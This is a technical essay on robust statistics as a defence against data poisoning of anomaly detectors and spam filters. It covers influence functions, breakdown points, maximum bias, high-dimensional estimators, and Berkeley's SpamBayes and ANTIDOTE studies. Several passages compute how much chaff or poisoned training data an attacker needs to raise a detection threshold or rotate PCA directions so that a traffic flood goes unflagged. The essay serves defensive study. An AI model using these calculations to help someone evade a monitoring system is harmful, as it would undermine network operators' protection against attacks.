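With c = 4.68σ, the bisquare influence peaks at 1.77σ for values about 2.1σ from the centre and vanishes beyond 4.68σ. An attacker who knows that the detector uses this estimator will therefore avoid extreme values. His data will shift the centre most if he places them about 2.1σ out on the side he wants it to move towards. A single poisoned measurement there looks ordinary, because nearly 2% of honest measurements lie at least that far out on the same side. The estimator protects well against careless errors, which can land anywhere, but less well against an attacker who can choose his values.

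Another weakness of redescending estimators is that the equation can have several solutions. Suppose 30% of the training data sit in a tight cluster 20σ from the honest traffic. The honest centre solves the equation, because the cluster has zero weight there, but so does the centre of the cluster, where the honest data have zero weight. The standard algorithm, which *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) describes for M-estimators in general, starts from the median and improves the estimate step by step. In this example it would end at the honest centre. An algorithm that started from the mean, 6σ from the honest traffic, would not be guaranteed to end there.

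### Hampel's optimality problem

The influence function also determines how precise an estimator is on clean data. In a large sample of n values, the estimation error is roughly the average of the n influences, so its variance is about V/n, where V = E[IF(X)²]. For normal data with variance σ², each value's squared influence on the median is πσ²/2, so V is about 1.57σ². For the mean, V is σ², so the median is only 64% as efficient.

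Hampel proposed choosing the estimator with the smallest V among those whose γ* is at most some cap c. Loh calls the solutions optimal B-robust estimators. For estimating the centre of normal data, the solution is Huber's estimator. The short proof takes the centre to be 0 and σ to be 1.

1. Every M-estimator of the centre satisfies E[IF(X)·X] = 1. This expresses the fact that when all the data shift by a small amount, the estimate shifts by the same amount.
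2. For any constant a, expanding the square gives E[(IF(X) − aX)²] = V − 2a + a². For a fixed a, minimising V is therefore the same as bringing the influence function as close as possible to the straight line ax.
3. Among functions that stay between −c and c, the closest to ax is the line itself, clipped at −c and c.
4. Choose a so that the clipped line satisfies the condition in step 1. The result is the influence function of Huber's estimator.

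The condition in step 1 also limits how low the cap can go. If the influence never exceeds c, then E[IF(X)·X] is at most c times the average of |X|, or 0.798c. For this to reach 1, c must be at least 1.253, which is the median's gross-error sensitivity, so no M-estimator of the centre of normal data has a smaller one.

| Estimator | Largest influence (γ*) | Efficiency on normal data |
|---|---|---|
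| Mean | unlimited | 100% |
| Huber, k = 1.5σ | 1.73σ | 96.5% |
| Huber, k = 1.345σ | 1.64σ | 95% |
| Huber, k = σ | 1.46σ | 90% |
| Median | 1.25σ | 64% |

Replacing the mean with Huber's estimator at k = 1.345σ lowers the efficiency by 5% and reduces the gross-error sensitivity γ* from infinity to 1.64σ. Replacing Huber's estimator with the median lowers the efficiency by another 31 percentage points and reduces γ* by less than a quarter. The bisquare estimator with c = 4.68σ also has an efficiency of 95%, but its γ* is 1.77σ, so it is slightly worse than Huber's by Hampel's criterion.

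Hampel's result concerns vanishingly small contamination, but simulations suggest that Huber's estimator also does well with larger amounts. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) extends the sensitivity curve from one bad point to m bad points. It compares Huber's estimator with two others that have smoother score functions, all tuned to the same efficiency. Huber's estimate moved least at every contamination level tested.

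### An attacker who can alter every point

The influence function assumes complete control of a few data points, which does not fit an attacker who adds a little chaff to every time slice. Lai and Bayraktar (2018), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, define an influence function for this kind of attack. Their attacker sees the whole sample of N values and changes each xₙ by an amount Δxₙ of his choice, subject to a budget:

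(1/N) Σ|Δxₙ|ᵖ ≤ ηᵖ

With p = 1, the budget η limits the average size of the changes, and with p = 2 it limits their root mean square. The adversarial influence function is the largest change the attacker can cause in the estimate, divided by η, in the limit as η goes to zero. As p approaches zero, the budget limits only how many points the attacker changes, as in the classical setting.

The adversarial influence of any translation-equivariant estimate of a centre is at least 1, because an attacker who adds η to every value moves the estimate by η. The mean achieves this minimum because it moves by the average of the changes, which cannot exceed η for any p of 1 or more. Lai and Bayraktar therefore call the mean the most robust estimator against these attacks.

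Huber's estimator does worse because small changes to clipped points have no effect on it. The attacker leaves those points alone and uses his whole budget on the share β of points inside the limit. With p = 2, the adversarial influence is √(1/β). Trimming has the same drawback. The median is the extreme case because the attacker can concentrate his budget on the one or two middle values that determine it. Lai and Bayraktar's general formula gives an influence of √(N/2) when the number of values N is even, which is about 32 for a week of 2,016 measurements.

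| Estimator | Classical γ* (normal data) | Adversarial influence (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | unlimited | 1 |
| 5% trimmed mean | 1.83σ | 1.05 |
| Huber, k = 1.345σ | 1.64σ | 1.10 |
| 25% trimmed mean | 1.35σ | 1.41 |
| Median | 1.25σ | about 32 |

The ranking is exactly reversed. But the figure for the median is misleading on its own, because it holds only for changes too small to reorder the measurements. The middle values in a week of traffic are very close together, so any useful attack soon has to shift many measurements.

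The median still does badly under more realistic budgets. Suppose the volumes on a link are normal with a mean of 10 gigabytes and a standard deviation of 3, and the attacker again has 403 gigabytes of chaff for the week, which raises the mean by 0.2 however he divides it. He can use all of it to raise the slots that already carry between 10 and 11.76 gigabytes, about 22% of the week, to 11.76. Half the slots then carry at least 11.76 gigabytes, so the median rises by about 1.76, nearly nine times as much as the mean, and none of the altered slots looks unusual. The attacker must know how much honest traffic each slot will carry, which is easier for Lai and Bayraktar's attacker, who sees all the data before changing any.

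An owner may face attackers of both kinds, so Lai and Bayraktar also minimise the adversarial influence (with p = 2) subject to a cap on γ*. This is Hampel's problem with the adversarial influence in place of the variance. For normal data, the best score function is steepest at the centre and levels off gradually, whereas Huber's has a sharp corner. In their worked example, the data follow an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the cap on γ* is 3. Their formulas give an adversarial influence of about 1.008, less than 1% above the minimum. They caution that these results describe only vanishingly small changes to the data and leave larger ones to future work.

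## How far an estimate can move before it breaks down

A detector's owner is likely to face a share of poisoned data, such as 5% or 20%, that lies between a vanishingly small amount and enough to ruin the estimate. The maximum bias is defined for every share in that range.

### The maximum bias curve

The maximum bias is the furthest an attacker with a contamination fraction ε can move the estimate T from its clean value:

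b(ε; T, F) = sup_G |T((1 − ε)F + εG) − T(F)|

*When does the Tukey median work?* (2020) defines the breakdown point as the smallest fraction ε of poisoned data at which the maximum bias, the farthest an attacker can move the estimate, becomes infinite. The maximum bias is zero when ε is zero and never decreases as ε grows, because an attacker with more data than he needs can make the surplus look like honest data.

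In regular cases, the slope of this curve at zero is the gross-error sensitivity γ*. It can't be smaller, because the attacker can always put all the bad data at the most influential point. It could in principle be larger, because the attacker may choose a new G for each ε, whereas the influence function keeps x fixed while ε shrinks. For the median and Huber's estimator on normal data, the slope is exactly γ* despite this extra freedom.

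For the median, the attacker does best by placing all his data above the new median m, which leads to the same equation as in the derivation of its influence function, (1 − ε)F(m) = ½. For standard normal data, F(m) is Φ(m), the share of a standard normal distribution below m, so

b(ε) = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

| Contamination fraction ε | Maximum bias of the median | Straight-line estimate, 1.253ε |
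|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| 10% | 0.140 | 0.125 |
| 25% | 0.431 | 0.313 |
| 40% | 0.967 | 0.501 |
| 49% | 2.062 | 0.614 |
| 50% | unlimited | 0.627 |

The figures are in standard deviations. The straight line is accurate enough at 5% contamination, but at 40% it gives barely half the true shift. The curve climbs slowly towards infinity, and even at 49.9% contamination the median is off by at most 2.9 standard deviations.

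For other distributions, the straight-line prediction can be too high. On the link with quiet and busy hours, where few measurements lie near the median of 10 gigabytes, γ* was 13.9 gigabytes, which predicts a shift of 1.39 gigabytes at 10% contamination. The actual maximum is 1.19 gigabytes, because added contamination shifts the median less once it moves into the range where the busy-hour measurements are closer together.

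Collecting more data does not reduce the maximum bias. With 2,016 clean measurements, the median's standard error is about 0.028σ, less than half of the 0.066σ bias that 5% contamination can cause. Four times as much data would halve the standard error but leave the maximum bias unchanged. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) makes the same point about a multivariate version of the median, whose behaviour in large samples depends mainly on its maximum bias.

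### Why no estimator of the centre beats the median

Huber showed in 1964 that the median has the smallest possible maximum bias for normal data. His argument resembles the earlier proof that no translation-equivariant estimate can have a breakdown point above one half.

1. Take two possible versions of the honest traffic, both normal with a standard deviation of 1, one centred at −b and the other at b. Call their densities f₁ and f₂.
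2. In each case, let the attacker add whatever is missing to bring the mixture up to (1 − ε) times the larger of f₁ and f₂ at every point. Both mixtures are then identical.
3. The area under the larger of the two densities is 2Φ(b). The attacker has exactly enough data when 2(1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1, which is the equation for the median's maximum bias.
4. Any estimator returns the same number for both mixtures, so it is wrong by at least b in one of the two cases.

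At 10% contamination, b is 0.14, so if the attacker uses this strategy, no method can distinguish traffic centred at −0.14 from traffic centred at 0.14.

### A detector with a threshold at three standard deviations

Suppose legitimate traffic volume is normally distributed with a known standard deviation σ, and a detector flags any volume more than 3σ above the median of its training data. An attacker plans a flood that will push the volume to 3.5σ above the legitimate median. The detector will miss it if poisoning has raised the training median by 0.5σ. Since Φ(0.5) = 0.691, the equation above gives 1 − ε = 0.5/0.691 = 0.723, so the attacker needs to control about 28% of the training data. A smaller flood at 3.1σ requires moving the median by only 0.1σ, which takes about 7%.

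In a week of five-minute measurements, 28% is about 47 hours of traffic and 7% is about 12 hours. The straight-line estimate would have given 40% and 8% instead. The median's breakdown point is 50% in both cases. By Huber's result, no other estimate of the centre can guarantee better than 28% and 7%, and most do worse. Huber's own estimator with k = 1.345σ is far more efficient on clean data, but it lets the larger flood through when about 23% of the measurements are poisoned.

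Here the owner reads the maximum bias curve backwards, starting with a shift that matters and finding the contamination that causes it. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* is named after the finite-sample version of this contamination level, the smallest share of the data an attacker must replace to move an estimate by a set amount. Replacement helps the attacker because he can overwrite the lowest honest measurements with high ones. The median's curve becomes Φ⁻¹(½ + ε), which is twice as steep at zero as before, and the two floods require replacing only about 19% and 4% of the data.

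*The Threshold Breakdown Point* also applies the idea to a small medical trial, in which 10 men took calcium and 11 took a placebo to see whether calcium lowers blood pressure. The original data show no significant effect. Changing one man's measurement can make the effect significant at the 5% level, but not at the 0.1% level. The robust estimates used in the test do not break down completely until half of the measurements in the smaller group are corrupted.

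Defining breakdown as a shift of a set size is also useful when the estimate cannot go to infinity, as with a ranking. In *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023) study how easily an attacker can change the consensus of many people's rankings. In one example with four items, altering less than 5% of the distribution could reverse the order of more than half the pairs.

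### Estimating σ from the same data

An owner rarely knows σ and usually estimates it from the same traffic as the centre. The attacker can then raise the threshold in two ways at once. Suppose the detector estimates σ as 1.4826 times the MAD. Data placed well above the centre raise both the median and the MAD. If m is the new median and s the new MAD, in units of the true σ, half of the mixture lies within s of m, so

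(1 − ε)[Φ(m + s) − Φ(m − s)] = ½.

At 9% contamination, m is 0.12 and s rises from 0.67 to 0.76. The estimate of σ is about 13% too high, so the threshold is 0.12 + 3 × 1.13, or about 3.5. The flood now requires only 9% contamination, down from 28%.

| Size of the attack | Contamination needed, σ known | Contamination needed, σ estimated from the MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1σ | 7% | 2% |
| 3.5σ | 28% | 9% |
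| 4σ | 41% | 15% |
| 5σ | 49% | 24% |

Most of the damage now comes through the spread, because the threshold multiplies any error in it by three, yet the breakdown point is still 50%. None of the poisoned measurements has to be extreme. In the 9% case, each only has to be more than about 0.9σ above the centre, and 18% of honest measurements are at least that high. If the standard deviation replaced the MAD, poisoning about 4% of the measurements would be enough, even if the attacker kept every poisoned measurement below the original threshold.

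An attacker can also exploit this weakness to lower the threshold and cause false alarms. Placing 10% of the data just below the centre, at −0.14σ, moves the median down to that point and shrinks the MAD. The threshold falls to about 2.5σ, and the share of legitimate traffic above it rises from 0.13% to about 0.6%.

The calculation is this simple only because the median and the MAD both have simple formulas. For M-estimators that use an estimated spread, *The Threshold Breakdown Point* gives upper and lower bounds, because an exact answer usually can't be found. In its simulations with 1,000 observations, heavy-tailed data let the attacker move such estimates further at the same contamination level, and the breakdown point does not reflect this difference. An owner can avoid much of the problem with a trustworthy estimate of σ from another source, such as data from before the attacker had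 access to the network. For the 3.5σ flood, using that estimate would triple the contamination the attacker needs.

### Many features at once

A detector for a whole network has to estimate a centre for many features together, such as the volumes on d links. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each feature separately. It becomes infinite only if the median of at least one feature does, which takes half the data, so its breakdown point is one half however many features there are. (It does not follow rotations of the axes, so Maronna's much lower limit does not apply.)

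The maximum bias, however, grows with the number of links. The attacker can raise the volume on every link in the same poisoned time slots. Each link's median then moves by b(ε), and the centre moves by √d times as much. At 10% contamination, the shift is 0.14σ for one link, 1.4σ for 100 links and 14σ for 10,000.

Suppose the volumes on 100 links vary independently, each with standard deviation σ, and the detector flags any slot whose total volume is more than three standard deviations above the sum of the medians. The standard deviation of the total is only 10σ, because independent variations partly cancel. The attacker's shifts add up because they are all in the same direction, so moving each median by 0.05σ moves the sum by 5σ, or half a standard deviation of the total. This takes about 4% of the data, compared with 28% to move a single link's median by half of that link's standard deviation.

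Other simple methods have the same problem. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, point out that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can be off by about ε√d. So can the mean, even without the obvious outliers. The Tukey median avoids the √d by considering the data from every direction and choosing the point that is most central in its worst direction, but the fastest known algorithms for it take time exponential in d. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) describes a "striking tension between robustness and computational efficiency" in high dimensions that does not exist for a single feature.

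Two groups working independently in 2016 found algorithms that largely resolve this tension. One method from Diakonikolas and colleagues repeatedly filters the data. For normal data with the same known variance in every direction, it works roughly as follows:

1. Compute the mean of all the points and find the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would show, return the mean.
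3. Otherwise, discard points that lie too far out in that direction and start again.

The filter works because a few points cannot move the mean far without increasing the variance. If 10% of the points shift the mean by 1σ, they must lie about 10σ from the honest centre on average, which raises the variance in that direction from σ² to nearly 10σ². In general, with σ = 1, a shift of δ adds about δ²/ε to the variance. The filter cannot react to excess variance smaller than about ε log(1/ε), because an attacker who deletes a share ε of the honest points can change the variance by that much. Setting the two equal gives a largest undetected shift of about ε√log(1/ε), which does not depend on d.

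Diakonikolas and colleagues also handle normal data whose mean and covariance are both unknown. With roughly d²/ε² samples, their error in total variation distance is at most a constant times ε log^{3/2}(1/ε), which again does not depend on the dimension d. Total variation distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the true and estimated distributions.

*Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) gives an algorithm that uses the coordinate-wise median as a rough centre and discards every point too far from it. The algorithm then splits the directions into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. In the low-variance half, the attacker can't have moved the mean much, so the ordinary mean is good enough. The algorithm repeats the process on the other half until one direction is left, where it takes the median. For normal data with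 equal variance in every direction, the error is of order ε√log d. For 500 features, √log d is about 2.5, while √d is about 22. Their implementation took a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 points in 500 dimensions.

Real traffic may not be normally distributed, and estimates are less accurate under weaker assumptions. Lai and colleagues show that if the clean data are only assumed to have bounded fourth moments, the worst-case error of any algorithm is at least of order ε^{3/4}, rather than ε. At 10% contamination, ignoring constants, that is 0.18 instead of 0.10.

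Some of these newer estimators have lower breakdown points than the coordinate-wise median. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) presents one that is practical to compute, with a contamination error of order ε√log(1/ε) and a breakdown point of about 28%. An owner who compared only breakdown points would choose the coordinate-wise median, even though its error could be much larger with thousands of features and 5% contamination.

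Later work has removed the remaining logarithm from the error bound in Huber's gross-error model. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, 2023) gives an algorithm that reaches an error of order ε with about d/ε² samples, in time almost proportional to the size of the data, when ε is below a small constant. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite evidence that no efficient algorithm can improve on their 2016 guarantees by more than a constant factor when the attacker can also inspect and delete honest points.

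Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, determine the best possible accuracy for every contamination fraction below one half, however long the computation takes. With N samples, the smallest achievable worst-case squared error is, up to constant factors, the larger of

σ²d / (N(1 − 2ε)) and σ²ε² log(e/(1 − 2ε)).

The second term is the error that more data cannot reduce. It does not depend on d, and it grows only logarithmically as ε approaches one half, much like the median's curve for a single feature. The first term is ordinary sampling error, but with N(1 − 2ε) samples instead of N, as if each bad measurement cancelled out a clean one. If 806 of the 2,016 measurements in a week are bad, the sampling error is about the same as with 404 clean measurements.

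## How security researchers adopted the two measures

Security researchers took up the breakdown point in 2004, more than a decade before the high-dimensional algorithms appeared. In *Resilient Aggregation in Sensor Networks*, Wagner (2004) asked which summaries of sensor readings stay meaningful when an attacker controls a few of the sensors. As far as he knew, he was the first to point out that robust statistics was relevant to the problem.

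### Captured sensors

Wagner's example is a building that averages the temperatures of all its rooms and turns on the air conditioning when the average passes a threshold. An occupant who likes a cold office holds a cigarette lighter under one sensor. That sensor's reading rises by hundreds of degrees, which pushes the average past the threshold and cools the whole building. Encrypting the sensor's messages would not help, because the sensor really is that hot. Wagner concludes that the average is the wrong thing to compute, regardless of the protocol.

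In his model, n sensors send their readings to a trusted base station, which combines them with a function f. Let rms(f) be the typical (root-mean-square) error of f without an attack, and rms*(f, k) its error under the worst attack that changes up to k readings. Wagner calls f (k, α)-resilient if

rms*(f, k) ≤ α · rms(f).

An α of 2 means an attacker who controls k sensors can at most double the usual error. Wagner defines the breakdown point as the largest share of sensors, k/n, for which rms*(f, k) is finite. He interprets it as the share an attacker can capture before security breaks down.

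| Function | Breakdown point | Wagner's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, maximum, sum, average | 0 | insecure |
| Average with readings cut off at fixed limits | none given | problematic |
| 5% trimmed average | 5% | better |
| Median | 50% | much better |
| Count of sensors reporting "yes" | none given | acceptable |

Wagner applied these ratings to existing software. TinyDB, a database system for sensor networks, offered the minimum, maximum, sum, average and count, and a single captured sensor could control all of them except the count. Those four functions therefore had a tolerance of zero, which is the closest Wagner came to computing a tolerance for a real system. He analysed the median and the trimmed average only as formulas, and he ran no experiments.

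Two rows have no breakdown point because, as Wagner warns, the measure is informative only when an estimate has no upper limit. If the base station treats readings above 40°C as 40°C and readings below 0°C as 0°C, the average can never become infinite. But with 100 sensors whose readings have a standard deviation of 2°C, by Wagner's formula, one captured sensor can triple the usual error.

The factor α is more useful than the breakdown point when the attacker has only a few sensors, but Wagner's values for the median and the trimmed average are wrong. His appendix puts the 95th percentile of normally distributed readings 1.645σ/√n above the mean instead of 1.645σ. For an attacker who always pushes the estimate upwards, the corrected α is about √(1 + 4k²/n) for the median, not √(1 + 0.101k²), and about √(1 + 13.4k²/n) for the 5% trimmed average, not 1 + 6.278k/n. If the attacker captures 4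 of 100 sensors, Wagner's formulas give 1.25 for the trimmed average and 1.6 for the median. The corrected formulas give 1.8 for the trimmed average and 1.3 for the median, so the median is the more resilient of the two. The error does not affect the breakdown points.

Wagner assumes an attacker who sees all the readings before deciding which to change and what to change them to. He considers this unrealistic but uses it because it simplifies the definitions, and he found that weaker attackers did almost as well in his examples. He does limit the number of sensors the attacker controls, since capturing each one takes some effort or luck. He expects an attacker to control two or three, not half the network.

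He also describes a case where robust summaries are a bad choice. A fire alarm may have to go off as soon as one sensor detects smoke, but a median would ignore that sensor. The designer of such an alarm has to accept that an attacker can set it off.

### A limit that depends on the required accuracy

A base station summarises its readings, whereas a spam filter learns a rule for telling two classes apart. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, had already worked out how much malicious data such a learner can tolerate. Their learner requests labelled examples from either of two classes, such as legitimate connections and attacks. Each time, with probability ε, an adversary substitutes any example he likes. He has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution of honest examples and the learning algorithm's internal state. The learner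 succeeds if, with high probability, it misclassifies less than a share r of each class.

Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee this unless

ε < r/(1 + r).

The contamination fraction must be below about 9.1% for a target error of 10%, and below 0.99% for a target of 1%. In the following proof for the 10% target, the examples are network connections.

1. Suppose two kinds of connection, A and B, are hard to classify and all others are easy. Under one possible rule, A is legitimate and B is an attack. Under the other, A is an attack and B is legitimate.
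2. Under either rule, let the hard kind make up 10% of the honest examples in each class. If A is legitimate, for example, 10% of legitimate connections are of kind A and 10% of attacks are of kind B.
3. The adversary always supplies the hard kind that belongs to the other class. If A is legitimate, he adds B to the legitimate examples and A to the attacks.
4. Set ε to 1/11. Honest examples of the hard kind then make up 10% of the remaining 10/11 of each class, which is also 1/11. A and B are equally common in both classes, so the training data look the same whichever rule is true.
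5. Whatever the learner decides about A and B, it misclassifies at least 10% of some class under at least one of the two rules.

Huber's proof that no estimator beats the median uses the same idea, with poison that makes two different honest distributions look identical. More data or computing power cannot help in either case. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) still cites Kearns and Li for the result that the noise rate is essentially a lower bound on the error any learner can achieve.

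Kearns and Li also show that if ε is below r/4, a learner can succeed by choosing a rule that disagrees with as few of the training examples as possible, at least when the number of possible rules is finite, though finding that rule may take impractically long. For a target error of 10%, the highest tolerable contamination therefore lies between 2.5% and 9.1%. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that a learner facing contamination only Δ below the upper limit needs at least on the order of r/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d measures how rich the set of possible rules is. Halving Δ quadruples the first term.

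The limit is this low because the adversary chooses the errors. If labels are flipped at random, learners of many kinds of rule can tolerate any error rate below one half.

Kearns and Li found much stricter limits for learners that see examples of only one class, as anomaly detectors usually do. For rules that combine conditions on n yes/no attributes with "and", such a learner needs ε to be below r/(n − 1), where r is the target error, if it must succeed with probability at least 1 − 1/n. With 50 attributes and a target error of 10%, the limit is about 0.2%. The result does not apply directly to a detector with a centre and a threshold, because it covers a different kind of rule and requires accuracy for every possible distribution of traffic. Still, it shows that learning from normal traffic alone, one of the attractions of anomaly detection, can greatly reduce the tolerance to poison.

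These limits resemble the maximum bias curve much more than the breakdown point, because they depend on how much error the owner can accept. They apply to whole classes of rules, and Kearns and Li did not calculate a tolerance for any working filter or detector.

### Robust statistics in the Berkeley group's work

Another group at Berkeley studied attacks on learning systems more broadly. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues proposed a taxonomy of attacks and discussed various defences. They developed the taxonomy further in *The security of machine learning* (2010), which considers how the type of attack affects the losses to both sides. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, whether he is after particular targets, and whether he can influence the training data. The group calls attacks on the training data causative, and attacks that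 only probe the finished model for weaknesses exploratory.

Security researchers adopted robust statistics as a defence against causative attacks. In his 2010 thesis, Nelson divides such defences into those that remove malicious data before training and those that make the learning algorithm less sensitive to it.

For SpamBayes, the group chose to remove the data. Their defence, called Reject On Negative Impact, trains the filter with and without each candidate message and compares the two versions on messages whose correct labels are known. It discards any message that causes substantially more errors. Huang and colleagues report that the defence rejected every dictionary email they tested. The filter's accuracy fell from 98% to 95% on legitimate mail and rose from 80% to 87% on spam.

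Like a sensitivity curve, this defence measures the effect of adding one training point, but on the filter's accuracy rather than on an estimate. It does not measure how many malicious messages the filter could tolerate. It also requires correctly labelled test messages, and the owner of an anomaly detector trained on unlabelled traffic has no equivalent labelled data.

Nelson uses robust statistics to argue for less sensitive algorithms. He defines the gross-error model, the breakdown point, the influence function and the gross-error sensitivity, and advises designers to look for a high breakdown point and a bounded influence function. He suggests using the measures to find weaknesses in existing systems, compare alternatives and design new procedures. He cites earlier work, including Wagner's and a 2004 paper by Andreas Christmann and Ingo Steinwart on learning methods with bounded influence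 functions. This part of the thesis gives no breakdown point for SpamBayes or for any detector.

Nelson treats Kearns and Li's limit similarly. He calls it interesting and useful, and notes that it covers attacks with any of the goals in the taxonomy, but adds that not all learning systems fit their model. He does not apply it to SpamBayes, although the filter learns from two labelled classes. The dictionary emails had made SpamBayes unusable at about 1% contamination. Kearns and Li's limit permits a target error of 10% at any contamination below 9.1%, so it does not explain that failure. The weakness lay in how SpamBayes scored words, which the limit does not take into account because it holds for every possible learner.

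Nelson also considers combining several models, or "experts", and giving more weight to those that have performed well. These methods need no limit on the contamination fraction. They guarantee that the combined predictions will be nearly as good as those of the best expert in hindsight, but this guarantee is of little use if the attacker can poison all the experts. They also require the correct answer to be available after each prediction.

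The group followed the advice about robust procedures when it rebuilt a network-traffic detector, ANTIDOTE, around a robust form of principal component analysis. In their 2011 overview, Huang and colleagues credit this kind of method with "desirable robustness properties" but do not state a breakdown point. They show the original detector's weakness with experiments that measured how often attacks evaded it at different volumes of chaff. For ball-shaped detectors, the group derived the number of attack points needed to move the ball a given distance, rather than a breakdown point.

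Nelson writes in his thesis that relatively few learning systems had been explicitly designed for statistical robustness, though he expected that to change. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) says that earlier studies of poisoning had covered only simple anomaly detection methods.

### Why the measures suited security

Security researchers had good reasons to like these measures even when they did not calculate them. Nelson describes an attack on a learning system as a game in which the defender chooses a learning algorithm and the attacker, who may know that choice, then chooses how to corrupt the data. The defender therefore has to compare algorithms before seeing an attack. Experiments can only test attacks that somebody has thought of, whereas a breakdown point covers every distribution G the attacker could choose.

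Planning for the worst G also fits Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. Huang and colleagues generally assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and often something about the training data. Neither the breakdown point nor the gross-error sensitivity relies on hiding anything from the attacker.

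The breakdown point is a single number, so it also makes estimators easy to rank, and statisticians had already calculated it for many of them. Wagner could take values from the literature, such as 29% for the Hodges–Lehmann estimator and 25% for the average of the first and third quartiles.

### The assumptions that came with them

Both measures assume that the honest data follow a well-behaved distribution. Wagner uses normally distributed readings, and Nelson describes the bulk of the data as coming from a known model. Network traffic fits this assumption less well. Huang and colleagues distinguish a few "elephant" flows, which carry most of the traffic, from many "mouse" flows, which are nearly empty most of the time and occasionally spike. On a mouse flow, the idle slots lower the MAD's breakdown point, as on the link that was idle 30% of the time. Harmless spikes also reduce the tolerance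 left for an attack if the owner counts them as contamination. If 5% of the slots contain such spikes, an estimator that can absorb 50% bad data can absorb only 45% from the attacker.

Both measures describe training on one fixed data set. If a model is retrained repeatedly, an attacker may combine many weak attacks into a strong one, so a breakdown point calculated for one week's data does not limit the total effect over many weeks. Huang and colleagues call repeated retraining perhaps the most desirable but least understood part of learning against an adversary, and say that how to retrain securely remains an open question.

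Neither measure helps an owner estimate what share of the data an attacker is likely to control. Wagner had a reasonable answer for sensors, because each one takes some effort to capture and contributes one reading. Sending more email or traffic takes much less effort. A breakdown point of 50% is therefore reassuring only if something else keeps the attacker's share low.

A share of data points is also a poor measure of chaff, so Huang and colleagues use the alteration model instead of the insertion model for the traffic detector. Wagner drew much the same distinction in 2004. He noted that robust statistics deals with both small errors in many observations and large errors in a few, and he chose to work on large errors because they matched captured sensors. The breakdown point he used was designed for large errors in a few observations, while chaff spread thinly over a whole week causes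 small errors in many.

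## A traffic detector built on a 50% breakdown point

Rubinstein and colleagues in the Berkeley group designed ANTIDOTE to watch a backbone network for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic, and to replace an older detector based on ordinary principal component analysis (PCA). They built it around estimators with the highest possible breakdown point, even though the breakdown point is poorly suited to thinly spread chaff. Nelson describes both detectors at length in his thesis, and *Integrity Attack Case Study*, a book chapter by Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), returns to the example.

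### The PCA subspace detector

The experiments use data from Abilene, the backbone of the Internet2 network in the United States. In 2004 it had 12 nodes where traffic could enter or leave. A flow is all the traffic that enters at one node and leaves at another (or at the same one), so there are 12 × 12 = 144 flows. The network's owner would like to know the volume of each flow, but the backbone reports only the total volume on each link, every five minutes. Abilene had 54 links, made up of 15 connections between nodes, each counted in both directions, plus an entry link and an exit link at every node.

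A flow crosses 4.5 links on average, so a flood along one flow raises the volume on several links at once, though the rise on each may be small compared with normal traffic. In 2004, Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed looking for such floods in all the links together. They had noticed that link volumes tend to rise and fall in a few common patterns. On Abilene, four patterns account for most of the variance in the 54 link volumes.

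Each pattern is a direction in 54-dimensional space, that is, a list of 54 weights. The detector learns the directions from a week of traffic and then uses them to judge new traffic:

1. Subtract the mean volume of each link, so that the data are centred at zero.
2. Find the direction v, of length 1, along which the centred data have the largest variance.
3. Remove the variation along v from the data and repeat the search, until there are four directions. Together they span the normal subspace.
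4. Split each new measurement into a part that lies in the normal subspace and a residual that does not. Flag the measurement if the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold.

The threshold, known as the Q-statistic, comes from a formula that assumes normally distributed residuals. The owner retrains the detector every week.

How well the detector protects a flow depends on the angle between that flow and the normal subspace. Nelson measures this with a residual rate, the amount by which one extra unit of traffic on a flow lengthens the residual. If the rate is zero, the flow lies inside the normal subspace and a flood along it does not change the residual. On clean data, 99% of the flows had a median rate above 1. The two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles had very low rates, so a flood between those cities had a good chance of going undetected even without poisoning.

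The PCA detector also has problems that do not involve an attacker. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues studied a week of traffic from the Abilene and Geant backbones and found the method difficult to tune. By Nelson's account, they showed that its results depend heavily on how many directions the owner keeps, and that a routing outage during training can distort the normal subspace.

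### How chaff turns the learned directions

PCA chooses directions by variance alone, so an attacker who adds enough variance along one flow can pull a direction towards that flow. A flood along the same flow then falls largely inside the normal subspace.

Suppose the honest traffic has one dominant pattern with a standard deviation of 10 units, and traffic along the attacker's target flow varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. If PCA keeps only one direction, that direction will be the dominant pattern, and a flood along the target flow will land entirely in the residual. If the attacker adds chaff until the standard deviation along the target flow passes 10, PCA keeps that flow's direction instead, and the flood disappears from the residual. The dominant pattern also moves into the residual, which raises the threshold.

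The attacker needs less chaff to start turning the learned direction if the chaff rises and falls with the dominant pattern. Suppose he adds half a unit of chaff for every unit of that pattern, plus a constant amount so that he never has to remove traffic. This chaff has a standard deviation of only 5, but it turns the learned direction 27° towards his flow. A detector that keeps four directions is easier to attack, because he only needs to displace the weakest one.

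Timing also affects how much variance the attacker can add with a given volume of traffic. If he sends an average of m units per slot but concentrates them in a randomly chosen share p of the slots, he adds a variance of m²(1 − p)/p. With m = 1, the added variance is 1 if he uses half the slots, 9 if he uses a tenth and 99 if he uses a hundredth. If he sends the same amount in every slot, he raises the detector's mean but adds no variance.

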